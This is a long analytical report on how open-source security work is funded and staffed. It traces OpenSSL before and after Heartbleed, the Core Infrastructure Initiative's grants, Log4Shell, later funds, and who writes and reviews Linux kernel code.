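The project was also short of people. When Marquess wrote, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on, because none of the few qualified developers was free. Clients asked whether more money would help, and he turned some of them away. Most of the developers had day jobs, and they put those jobs, their families and OpenSSL itself ahead of paid contracts. Only Henson had no other job. Marquess, then one of hundreds of consultants on a US military programme, was stunned to learn that he earned over five times as much as Henson.

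Press reports put the size of the OpenSSL team at 11, four or one, and each figure seems to count something different. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) mentioned 11 developers who gave much of their time to the project, while The Register counted a core team of four. The figure of one refers to Henson, the only person who worked on OpenSSL full time. MIT Technology Review called him an employee, which is a little misleading because he lived on contract work. This division of work is close to the lopsided outcome in Diekmann's game, with Henson as the player who always acts.

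In the week after the disclosure, about 200 people donated a total of about $9,000, mostly in amounts of $5 or $10. That would pay for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate. Marquess thought that a few thousand individuals could not and should not carry the cost, and that the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for at least six full-time developers. Many of the figures in the press came from Marquess, who was asking for money, but his main point, that almost none of the income paid anyone to look for flaws, doesn't depend on the exact sums. In an article that Portside reposted, he said OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

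### The damage and the repair

Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found heartbeats enabled on 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its survey, which accounted for about half a million certificates. Codenomicon had suggested that 66% of encrypted sites were vulnerable, but that figure was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, and many of those servers ran unaffected versions of OpenSSL or had no encryption.

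*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. Two days after the disclosure, 60% of these encrypted sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran web servers known to be affected. The upper estimate of 55% assumes that all of those sites started out with the flaw. The lower estimate uses the fact that OpenSSL introduced two newer versions of TLS in the same release as heartbeats. In a separate survey, about 33% of sites offered one of those versions, and 73% of these ran an affected server, which gives 24%. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

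All but five of the top 100 sites had patched within a day, and all of the top 500 within two days. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and about 3% in early June, with most of the drop in the first two weeks. CircleID's *Open Source Software Is the Worst Kind Except for All Others* (2014) took this speed as evidence that open source, though it doesn't prevent bugs, makes them very fast to fix. That is fair for websites, but when Durumeric and colleagues scanned the public internet on 24 April, they found 588,686 vulnerable machines. Of these, 56% were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, many of which their owners probably could not patch at the time.

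Patching was also not enough for a site whose private key had leaked. The site needed a new key and a new certificate (the document by which browsers recognize the site), and it needed to revoke the old certificate. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. These sites were slow to patch, so the 10% figure probably understates the overall replacement rate. But *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang et al., 2014), which covered vulnerable sites more broadly, reported that after three weeks administrators had yet to reissue over 73% of vulnerable certificates and had yet to revoke over 87%.

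Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw before April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempts before the disclosure. But the recordings covered only some months of the two years before it, and they would show widespread scanning more readily than an attack on a few chosen targets. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April the researchers had counted 5,948 attempts, though two-thirds came from a public service that checked whether sites were vulnerable. Thieves took about $6,500 in bitcoin from 12 customers of one exchange, who later got it back. In April, according to Datamation, Schneier rated the flaw 11 on a scale of 1 to 10. In June he wrote that the actual damage had been minimal but that restoring security had been very expensive.

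Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues looked up contact addresses for machines that were still vulnerable, split the 4,648 contacts into two groups at random, and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, against 26.8% of the group not yet emailed, a relative increase of 47%. Only 17 administrators answered a follow-up survey, but all of them had already known about Heartbleed. They usually explained that they had missed some machines or did not control them. So some users who knew about the fix still needed somebody to tell them where to install it, and university researchers did so as part of a study.

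### Did the claim fail, or were there too few eyes?

Many people took Heartbleed as a refutation of Linus's law. In *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, on Coding Horror, the programmer Jeff Atwood called it a turning point for the law, although he still thought that public code gets better review than code only ten employees can see. Schneier complained that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and none took the time to review the code after its release.

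Marquess, by contrast, told Communications of the ACM that the adage is valid but that its key part is "enough eyes", since visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look. The Register wrote that perhaps only two people, Seggelmann and Henson, had studied the faulty code before others adopted it.

Marquess's own post makes this harder to accept, though. In a footnote he pointed out that many security researchers had examined OpenSSL closely, published papers about it and reported other flaws, and that finding this one would have boosted the reputation of any of them. They may have read the heartbeat code and missed the flaw, or they may have been reading other parts of the library, leaving the heartbeat code almost unreviewed. Nobody recorded which files they read, but the second explanation seems more likely because the flaw is so easy to see once someone points it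 out.

Durumeric and colleagues thought that a code review would probably have caught the bug. But Henson did review the code, and he knew it as well as anyone. Suppose a skilled reviewer had an even chance of noticing the missing check. Four working independently would then all miss it only about 6% of the time, but four reviewers would have been OpenSSL's entire core team. If so, Marquess is right that there were too few eyes, but the many-eyes claim remains weak as an argument about security, because millions of users had not produced a third reader.

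Defenders of open source replied that closed development does no better. In February 2014 Apple had fixed "goto fail", a flaw in its own TLS code that made its devices skip part of the check on whether a server was genuine. A post on hroy.eu argued that this was worse, because all Apple's users had to wait several days for the company to send a patch. Marquess also mentioned goto fail, which shows that a rich company can ship a simple and serious mistake too, though one example on each side can't show which approach makes more of them. Marquess's other example was an open-source flaw discovered in 2008. The Linux distribution Debian had been shipping a version of OpenSSL that could generate only a few hundred thousand different keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

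### Code quality and how the project was run

More reviewers would still have faced difficult code. OpenSSL's developers had written their own system for recycling memory because the standard ones were once slow. OpenBSD can overwrite old memory with filler before a program reuses it, so that a leak like Heartbleed would reveal nothing interesting. Flak's *heartbleed vs malloc.conf* explained that OpenSSL's recycling bypassed that protection. A later post on the same blog, *analysis of openssl freelist reuse*, reported that OpenSSL stopped working altogether with the recycling switched off, because of another bug that had gone unnoticed.

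This memory system, more than Heartbleed itself, finally drove the OpenBSD developers to start LibreSSL, their own version of the library. They pointed out that standard analysis tools had been unable to detect the memory errors. They had reason to dwell on OpenSSL's faults because they were promoting a rival. Still, if the code hid errors from automatic tools, it lowered everyone's chance of finding them, and adding reviewers is an inefficient way to make up for that.

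Some of the decisions that led to Heartbleed had little to do with money. Seggelmann and his co-authors had designed heartbeats mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that may lose data, and websites didn't need them. OpenSSL still turned them on by default, and administrators could turn them off only by rebuilding the software. Salz later removed them from ordinary TLS in *Remove TLS heartbeat, disable DTLS heartbeat*. The project had also accepted the feature without an adequate test. Mike Bland wrote a 455-line test dated 12 April 2014, five days after the disclosure, and Laurie added it to the code in *Merge branch 'mbland-heartbeat-test-1.0.2' into OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable*. A rule that new features need tests might have caught the bug, if the tester had thought to send a false length.

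Kamp, who thought the answer was to pay developers, also blamed the lack of money for the poor code. He blamed it for a bug tracker he called "write-only", meaning that people filed reports and nobody dealt with them, and for leftover support for systems such as 16-bit Windows. He has a point, because reviewing, testing and deleting old code all take time. But the contracts did bring in money, and they paid developers to add code. More such contracts would have given Henson more new code to review, so it mattered what the companies that began pledging funds later that month would agree to pay for.

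## The Core Infrastructure Initiative and the funds that followed

In the week of the Heartbleed disclosure, Eric Raymond told a reporter that the internet needed "a dedicated civil-engineering brigade" to hunt for such flaws, according to the article that Portside reposted. That would be different from relying on users who happen to read the code. On 24 April 2014, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium that promotes Linux, took a small step toward such a brigade by setting up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

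Twelve companies joined at the start: Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NetApp, Rackspace and VMware. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014), promised to replace appeals after a crisis with reviews that would identify needy projects in advance. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, presented the fund as an extension of the foundation's support for the Linux kernel, which included paying Linus Torvalds to work on it full time.

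### What the companies pledged

Zemlin asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years and offered each a seat on the steering committee, eWEEK reported. He said that everyone he called agreed. His calls let the companies coordinate, unlike the players in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, because a company that agreed could expect the others to pay the same amount.

Accounts differ on how much companies committed to the Core Infrastructure Initiative. In 2015 OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, wrote that 19 companies had committed almost $4 million. There were 19 companies by August 2014, but the sum dates from April of that year, when there were only 12.

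| Date | Companies | Pledges at $300,000 each | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 12 | $3.6 million | At least $3.9 million |
| May 2014 | 17 | $5.1 million | $5.4 million |
| August 2014 | 19 | $5.7 million | Roughly $5.5 million (February 2015) |

Schwartz (2014), in *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*, confirmed that each of the 12 firms pledged $100,000 a year. O'Neill reported the $3.9 million total in *Facebook, Google pledge $3.9 million for open-source initiative*. Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce joined in May, and Kerner (2014) reported Zemlin's new total in *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*. Both totals are $300,000 more than the companies' three-year pledges, which may be because the Linux Foundation listed itself among the backers and counted itself as paying the same amount. Hitachi and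 NEC brought the number of companies to 19, according to the Linux Foundation's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Adds New Members* (2014). Kerner (2015) reported the last total, which Zemlin described as committed over three years.

The fund had $5.5 million over three years, or about $1.8 million a year. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's foundation charged for consulting, $5.5 million would buy 22,000 hours, or roughly 11 years of one person's full-time work. Salaried developers cost less, so the money would have gone further. But Steve Marquess had asked for at least six full-time developers for OpenSSL alone, which over three years is 18 years of work.

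### How the fund chose projects and what it paid for

The steering committee consisted of the companies that paid. A seven-member advisory board helped it pick projects, and included Bruce Schneier, the kernel developers Alan Cox and Ted Ts'o, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. They looked for software that was critical to the internet and short of money. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first choices on 29 May:

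- OpenSSL, which received the pay of two full-time core developers.
- OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines.
- The Network Time Protocol (NTP) project, which keeps computers' clocks in step.
- The Open Crypto Audit Project, which was to audit OpenSSL's code.

Green had co-founded the audit project, so one of the fund's advisers had a stake in one of its first grants. Few people can audit cryptographic code, so some overlap was probably unavoidable.

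Zemlin told eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* that the fund did not disclose how much it gave individual projects. An exception is GnuPG, the encryption program that Linux distributions use to check that software packages are genuine. Werner Koch maintained it almost alone and was running out of money. The fund gave him $60,000 at the start of 2015. A month later his story became widely known, and in about a week he raised more than $100,000 from other donors, including Facebook and the payments company Stripe, as the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* recounts. The publicity brought in more money than the grant, but the grant came first, which is some evidence that the fund could find a project in trouble before the press did.

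The two paid developers at OpenSSL were Stephen Henson and Andy Polyakov. Henson already worked on OpenSSL full time, so for him the money replaced contract work on features that customers wanted. The Linux Foundation said in *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative* that the grants would also help developers streamline contributions from others, which a crowd can't do for a maintainer.

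The fund also paid for the OpenSSL team to meet in person for the first time in 15 years. At the meeting, the members drafted a release strategy, a coding style guide and a security policy. A meeting costs little compared with a year's salary.

The foundation also began a census of the hundreds of open-source projects that affect the internet's security, looking at how many other components depended on each, how large its community was and what resources it had. In 2015 it started a voluntary best-practices badge, for which a project assesses itself against a list of criteria. The badge certifies how a project works, for example whether it has a process for receiving vulnerability reports, but does not directly assess the code.

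### OpenSSL before and after

For most of these projects, public records show that the money arrived but little about its effects. OpenSSL is the exception because of *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). James Walden, of Northern Kentucky University, collected the project's published vulnerabilities, monthly versions of its code and the history of its changes up to the end of 2019. He also asked its developers for interviews, but only one agreed: Rich Salz of the internet company Akamai, who had joined the project a couple of months after Heartbleed.

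Walden used a regression discontinuity design. This method fits one straight line to the data before a cutoff date and another to the data after it, and treats the gap between the two lines at the cutoff as the effect of whatever happened then. For a measure y in month t, with the cutoff at month c, the model is

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε,

where D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from the cutoff onwards, and ε is the error. The level just before the break is α, and τ is the jump. The slope before the break is β₁, and β₂ is the change in slope.

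Walden's model of commits per month uses a cutoff of April 2014 and 50 months of data on either side. Walden estimated the level just before the cutoff (α) at 46.2 and the jump (τ) at 122.4, so the fitted number of commits rose from about 46 a month to about 169. Neither slope estimate is statistically significant, so the finding is the jump. Its standard error is about 31, so the true jump could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 185. Walden summarized this as a tripling by the end of 2016. The raw averages, 60 commits a month before Heartbleed and 195 after it, give about the same ratio.

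For the code, he set the cutoff at February 2015, when the project reformatted everything to match its new style guide, and studied the 25 months on either side.

| Measure | Just before the break | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | 46 | 169 |
| Authors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Statements of code | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Deepest nesting | 13 levels | 7 levels |
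| Style inconsistency (0 is perfectly consistent) | 57.0 | 4.1 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through code, and a reader or tester has more to check when it is high. It fell by 7.3% at the break and kept falling. The sudden drop in nesting (how deeply conditions and loops sit inside one another) may mean less, though it looks more impressive, because it came in the month the code was reformatted. Reformatting changes the layout of code and shouldn't change its logic, so part of the drop may come from how the measuring tool read the old layout.

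Deleting code was perhaps the most useful change. In the 25 months after Heartbleed, the developers removed 315 source files in commits that only deleted files. The deleted code included support for obsolete platforms and for SSLv2, an insecure protocol that attackers could still trick servers into using. Poul-Henning Kamp had complained about this kind of leftover code.

Walden counted 51 authors before Heartbleed and 554 after it, but 331 of the newcomers made only one commit, and some of the growth may come from changes in record-keeping. For example, the heartbeat code was committed under Henson's name, so a count of authors would miss Seggelmann, who wrote it. The project later moved to GitHub, which records outside authors by name.

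### The 91 vulnerabilities

Between 2014 and 2016 the project published and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, more than half of all those in its history up to 2019.

| Period | Vulnerabilities | Per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| Last four years before Heartbleed | 28 | 7.0 | 5.45 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

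The average of four a year is too low to be a fair baseline, because Walden spread the 64 over 16 years and the project began reporting vulnerabilities only in 2002. The last four years are a better comparison, and against them the rate rose fourfold and then returned to its earlier level.

OpenSSL probably did become safer even though people found as many flaws as before, because the count also depends on how hard they search. Far more people were working on the code in 2017 than in 2012, and automatic tools were testing it continuously. If more searching turned up the same number of flaws, and milder ones, there were probably fewer to find. This assumes that outsiders also kept looking after the publicity faded, which nobody measured.

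Walden drew a further conclusion from the fact that only five of the 91 flaws were in code written after Heartbleed. Removing 86 old flaws clearly made the library safer. But the low count is weak evidence that the new code was better, because even the oldest of it had been public for less than three years, and Heartbleed had lasted 2.2 years. In November 2022, well after Walden's data end, the project patched two serious flaws in version 3.0, both in code written after the clean-up.

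Only sixteen of the vulnerability reports in the project's history name the technique used to find the flaw. In all sixteen it was fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. Nine of the sixteen came from a service that Google runs for open-source projects. The 2016 audit that the fund paid for reported several potential bugs, including two that might have let an attacker run code, but only one published vulnerability is credited to the audit team, compared with the nine from Google's service. That count understates the audit's value, because an audit also gives developers a list of weak places that never become CVE entries.

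### How much of this was the money

A regression discontinuity can show that something changed in April 2014, but it can't separate the effects of changes that happened at about the same time. OpenSSL became world news that month, and donations came in. OpenBSD's developers and Google each started a rival version of the library, which gave the OpenSSL team a reason to hurry. The fund was another change, but it didn't announce its first grants until 29 May. Walden noted that activity began to change immediately after Heartbleed, so the grants can't have caused the earliest part of the rise.

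The later work more plausibly resulted from money. By December 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to 15 members, four of them paid to work full time, two by the fund and two from donations. The reformatting and most of the deletions followed in 2015. Nearly 1,500 unanswered issues had piled up by the time of Heartbleed, and people with day jobs tend to put off slow work like moving and sorting such a backlog.

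But paid work also came from other sources. Salz, who worked for Akamai, helped move the project to GitHub and set up automatic testing of every change. Google ran the fuzzing service. Ericson, in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, credits the project's growing community and its open-source principles. He is the community manager of the OpenSSL Foundation and has reason to prefer that explanation, though Walden's count of authors gives it some support.

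Comparing OpenSSL with other projects would help separate the effect of money from that of publicity. NTP and OpenSSH received grants without having a bug as publicized as Heartbleed, so a jump in their activity in mid-2014 would point to money, and no jump would point to publicity. Walden planned to compare OpenSSL with two other encryption libraries, BoringSSL and GnuTLS, and warned against generalizing from a single project. Without such a comparison, any estimate of the grants' effect has to assume that OpenSSL would otherwise have stayed on its earlier trend, but Heartbleed might have changed that trend even without new money.

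Some of the improvements needed attention more than money. Coverity, a code-analysis company, first scanned OpenSSL in 2006. OpenSSL's developers noted fixing bugs from its reports until January 2009, and then not again until 5 May 2014. The Linux Foundation's announcement of the fund cited Coverity's scans as evidence that open-source code is better than proprietary code, even though OpenSSL's developers seem to have ignored the reports for five years.

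The new review rules also cost little. From July 2014 a member of the core team had to approve every submission. That rule would not have stopped Heartbleed, because Henson was in the core team and approved the code. In 2017 the project began to require two approvals, which would have meant a second reviewer for Seggelmann's patch.

The pledges ran for three years, so the first round of money should have ended around 2017. Most of the gains outlasted it. At the end of 2019 complexity was still falling, and style inconsistency had risen only to 7.1, compared with 58.9 in April 2014. The project had 152 unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions), up from 42 in the version that contained Heartbleed, and they covered 64% of the code, up from 55% in 2016. Code size started growing again in 2016 as the team added features. Rules and tests are presumably easier to keep than to introduce,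 which would explain why a short grant could have a lasting effect here. A short grant would not have the same effect on triage, because new reports keep arriving after the money ends.

### Log4Shell: a critical library the fund had missed

The fund had also promised to find needy projects in advance, and Log4j put that promise to a hard test in December 2021. Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts hundreds of projects. Almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it, and developers had downloaded it 28.6 million times in the three months to November 2021.

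The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, came from a convenience feature that searched each line for special instructions before Log4j logged it and replaced them with the data they referred to. In July 2013 an outside contributor proposed a new kind of instruction that would make Log4j fetch the data through JNDI, Java's system for finding things by name, which could retrieve them from another computer. A program might log text that a visitor typed, such as the name in a failed login. An attacker could therefore type an instruction pointing to their own server into any field that the program logged, and Log4j would contact the server and run the code it sent back.

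The Log4j team reviewed the contributor's patch and accepted it on 18 July 2013. The flaw stayed in the code for more than eight years, nearly four times as long as Heartbleed. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately. Again, an employee of a large company had found the flaw long after millions of machines had come to depend on the code.

The US government had recently created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concluded that a focused review in 2013, by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI, could have identified the flaw, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that an extensive audit might have caught the flaw, but automated security testing would not have. This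 is an important difference from OpenSSL, because fuzzing finds code that breaks, and Log4j was doing what its developers had designed it to do. Free tools and donated computing time would have done little to find the flaw.

The Board's conclusion about what might have happened is open to dispute. Researchers had been warning publicly about JNDI for years. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two of them demonstrated how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, and others published related work in 2017 and 2019. Any of them could have read Log4j's source, but as far as anyone knows, none of them connected these attacks to Log4j until 2021. In terms of the detection formula, p was high for these researchers, but almost none of them were among the k people who reviewed Log4j. Paying one of them to review it for a week might have been enough to find the flaw, if somebody had thought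 of logging as a security problem.

Log4j also had much of what the best-practices badge rewards. The Board praised Apache's established procedures for vetting, testing and approving new code, and the 2013 patch went through them.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative probably never gave Log4j substantial support. The foundation's announcements of May and August 2014 name NTP, OpenSSH, OpenSSL and the audit project, but not Log4j. GnuPG joined the list by early 2015. The fund disclosed so little that a small later grant to Log4j is possible, but a substantial one is hard to reconcile with the Board's description of Log4j as "a particularly extreme example" of software whose developers nobody pays to maintain it. OpenSSL, OpenSSH and GnuPG exist to provide security, and NTP is a basic internet service, whereas a logging tool is hard to recognize as infrastructure until it fails.

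The repair was also harder to keep quiet than Heartbleed's, because Apache develops in the open and its developers were discussing the fix in public from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly obscured attack, and Apache hurried out the release the next day. The Board thought but could not confirm that the company had worked out the flaw from a preliminary version of the fix. Maintainers took 16 days from report to release, which is respectable for volunteers, but by then attackers could start exploiting the flaw as soon as users could start installing the fix.

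Users then had to find every copy of Log4j buried inside other products. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on this, while the fund's entire $5.5 million would have bought 22,000 hours at OpenSSL's consulting rate. The comparison gives some idea of how small the fund was beside the work it was meant to prevent, but it is a little unfair. An audit budget has to cover many libraries that turn out to be fine, and the Board pointed out that organizations would have had to patch even if someone had found the flaw earlier. The Board did not learn of any significant attack on critical infrastructure, though it depended on what victims chose to report. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

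The Board recommended that organizations help maintain the open-source software they use. It said federal agencies should let their technical staff work on the software they rely on as part of their regular duties, and companies should pay developers and security engineers for the projects they build into their products. The Board also proposed a pilot scheme to list the most widely used packages, estimate what their upkeep costs and find somebody to pay for it. The Linux Foundation had set out to do something similar with its census seven years earlier.

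### The successors

In 2020, the year before Log4Shell, the Linux Foundation combined the Core Infrastructure Initiative's work with other industry efforts in a larger body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In May 2022 the two foundations published a plan to improve open-source security, with a budget of about $150 million over two years. Per year, that would have been about forty times the old fund's budget. Companies pledged about $30 million at the launch, a fifth of the total. Both figures are for planned funding and don't show how much money reached projects.

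The plan also differed from the old fund in what it would buy. The workstreams the Board described included code audits, security training for developers, and software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a program. Such a list would have saved people a lot of searching for Log4j in December 2021. Four years later, the vast majority of open-source applications still didn't generate or ship one, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), which summarizes six authors who wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery. Training might have helped more directly, since the Board thought the Log4j developers might not have introduced the flaw if they had had access to it, but neither training nor these lists give maintainers more time.

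Alpha-Omega, which the OpenSSF started in 2022 with money from Microsoft and Google, comes nearer to that. Its Alpha half works with the maintainers of a few critical projects, and its Omega half was to run automated checks on thousands of less prominent ones. This division makes sense given the two cases above. Automated checks are cheap enough to apply widely, and they suit the kind of flaw that fuzzing found in OpenSSL. Finding a flaw like Log4j's takes a person who understands the design, so Alpha can help only if it has already selected the project.

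In 2022 the German government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which uses public money to maintain open-source software. Taxes are the traditional answer to free-riding because the beneficiaries can't decline to pay, but here German taxpayers are paying for software used around the world. The agency has funded work on Log4j, whose maintainers, like OpenSSL's, got paid time for upkeep only after a serious vulnerability had made their software famous.

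Money remains very unevenly spread. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292.2 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, took in $2.4 million, less than 1% as much. The Linux Foundation hosts many projects, from Kubernetes to PyTorch, and much of its income has nothing to do with finding flaws. Apache relies on volunteer labour by design, so its income was never meant to cover its developers' time. At OpenSSL's old consulting rate, a year of that income would have paid for fewer than five people across all of Apache's projects. Neither foundation's income includes the wages of developers whose employers assign them to work on open-source code.

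## The Linux kernel and the share of work done by paid developers

Those wages make up most of what companies spend on open source, and outsiders can trace them best in the Linux kernel. For each release, LWN publishes a breakdown of who wrote the changes and who employs them, and the Linux Foundation used similar data for a series of reports between 2008 and 2017. In the 1990s Raymond could describe the kernel as the work of enthusiasts, but by the time anyone counted developers' employers, paid developers were writing most of the changes.

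### How a change gets an employer

Every change to the kernel records its author's email address. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, and the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote a program called gitdm that matches these addresses with employers, so a change from an intel.com address counts towards Intel. But plenty of developers use a Gmail or kernel.org address, including many who are paid by a company. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman therefore keep lists of who works where, and write to developers to ask. They list developers known to work on the kernel in their own time under "none", and those whose situation they could not establish under "unknown".

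The share of unpaid work should lie between the "none" figure and the sum of the two. These limits are rough, because a laptop driver fix that a Red Hat engineer writes in their spare time still counts as Red Hat's work.

| Kernel versions | Known to be unpaid | Unknown | Range for unpaid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.11 to 2.6.24 (2008 report) | 13.9% | 12.9% | 13.9–26.8% |
| 3.3 to 3.10 (2013 report) | 13.6% | 3.3% | 13.6–16.9% |
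| 3.11 to 3.18 (2015 report) | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.8–15.8% |
| 3.19 to 4.7 (2016 report) | 7.7% | 6.8% | 7.7–14.5% |
| 4.8 to 4.13 (2017 report) | 8.2% | 4.1% | 8.2–12.3% |
| 5.10 (LWN, December 2020) | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.9–12.5% |

The unpaid share has fallen, though less steeply than the press coverage suggested. Computerworld highlighted the drop from 11.8% to 7.7% in the 2016 report. Over the same period the unknown share rose by 2.8 points, so the combined share of unpaid and unknown work fell by only 1.3 points. Some volunteers may have been counted as unknown instead of unpaid.

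The Linux Foundation attributed the decline to a shortage of kernel developers, saying that anyone who shows they can get code accepted soon receives job offers. If so, some of the paid developers are former volunteers, and unpaid work still mattered as a way into paid kernel jobs even as its share of the changes shrank.

No single company does close to a majority of the work on the kernel. Intel came first in the 2016 report. ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016) listed 14,384 developers for Intel, 8,987 for Red Hat and 8,571 for the unpaid group, but these must be numbers of changes. If the unpaid group's 8,571 is 7.7% of the total, the total is about 111,000, close to the almost 115,000 changes in the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*. That puts Intel at about 13% and Red Hat at 8%. In LWN's figures for version 5.10, Huawei led with 8.9%,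 followed by Intel (8.0%), Red Hat (5.7%), Google (5.2%) and AMD (4.3%).

The 2020 shares may not describe the kernel in 2026, because its developers have changed quickly. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counted 2,141 developers for the February release, a record at the time. LWN counted 2,479 for version 7.1 in June, according to *GNU/Linux Coverage in LWN (Mostly Kernel)* (Tux Machines, 2026), and *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported 3,021 for version 7.3 in October. First-time contributors rose from 16% of developers in February to 27% in October. Their employers are the hardest to establish, so the unknown share could well be higher now than in 2020.

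### What a count of changes leaves out

A change can be a corrected typo or a new scheduler, and each counts as one. By 2016, H Hartley Sweeten had made the most changes of any developer since version 2.6.11, with 5,960. He worked for an engraving-machine company near Phoenix, and much of his kernel work was cleaning up drivers for laboratory measurement cards. This was useful, but it doesn't make him the kernel's most influential author.

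Counting lines of code creates a different distortion. AMD's graphics driver takes up a large part of the kernel's source, mostly because of automatically generated header files that list hardware register addresses. Such files helped make version 7.3 the largest release so far, with 18,765 changes. Vaughan-Nichols attributed the rest of the growth to small fixes that people made with AI tools rather than to new features.

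Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* also attributes much of the recent rise to AI. Version 7.4 took in 19,671 commits during its merge window, the period at the start of each cycle when Torvalds accepts new work, compared with 13,229 for version 6.19. A company's share of these totals now depends partly on how freely its staff use AI tools.

Unpaid developers can outnumber paid ones on a project and still write only a small share of its changes. For version 2.6.24, Corbet (2008) counted 950 developers, 358 of whom had contributed a single patch. Suppose 60 of every 100 developers are unpaid and make one change each, while the other 40 are paid and make ten each. The paid developers then write 400 of the 460 changes, or 87%.

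### Who checks the code

The employer shares above mostly measure who writes code, and writing a driver is not security work. The kernel's records also offer some evidence about who checks the code. Each maintainer who passes a patch on towards Torvalds adds a "Signed-off-by" line, so the sign-offs by people other than the author show who let the change in. Corbet found that seven employers accounted for 70% of these sign-offs in version 2.6.24. In the 2016 report, Kroah-Hartman had added the most such lines of any developer. He is a fellow of the Linux Foundation, so the foundation's member companies indirectly pay him. Companies therefore employ many of the kernel's maintainers as well as its authors, which was not true of OpenSSL in 2012.

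Reviewers can also add a "Reviewed-by" line. In LWN's figures for version 7.0, Dmitry Baryshkov had the most, with 197, followed by Konrad Dybcio with 191 and Frank Li with 177. Baryshkov and Dybcio work for Qualcomm and Li works for NXP, and both companies make chips that run Linux. Much of what they review is support for their employers' own hardware. That makes sense because they know it best, but it means the people with the most reviews are not general reviewers for the rest of the kernel.

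Companies have more reason to pay for patches they need than for reviews of other people's. Jakub Kicinski, who works at Meta and helps run the kernel's networking code, tries to correct for this with a "review score", which is roughly the number of patches someone reviewed minus the number they posted (Kicinski, 2026, *netdev development stats for 7.1*). A company whose staff post 300 patches and review 50 would score about −250. Publishing the score can shame a company into reviewing more, but the score doesn't measure whether reviewers looked for security flaws. In Chromium, only about 1% of the review comments on code with known security problems were about security flaws, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for the kernel.

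### Machines that look for flaws

Much of the kernel's routine search for flaws is automatic, and Google pays for the best-known part of it. Google's syzbot service has run a fuzzer called syzkaller on the kernel around the clock since 2017. Syzkaller generates sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and runs them until something breaks. Syzbot then tries to produce a short program that reproduces the crash and emails it to the developers responsible for that code. Dmitry Vyukov, who created syzkaller at Google, described the service in a 2018 talk, *Syzbot and the Tale of Thousand Kernel Bugs*. Syzbot and a test robot run by Intel regularly rank at or near the top of LWN's lists of who reported the bugs fixed in each release.

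Google also runs OSS-Fuzz for other projects. It started the service in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, and OSS-Fuzz found nine of the OpenSSL flaws described earlier. Google supplies the computing power, and the projects, sometimes with outside help, write the small programs that feed malformed input to their code. The service reports bugs privately and normally makes the reports public after 90 days, whether or not there is a fix. By May 2025 Google credited it with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Google's figures depend on what it classes as a vulnerability, but even a tenth of them would exceed what most volunteer projects could find unaided.

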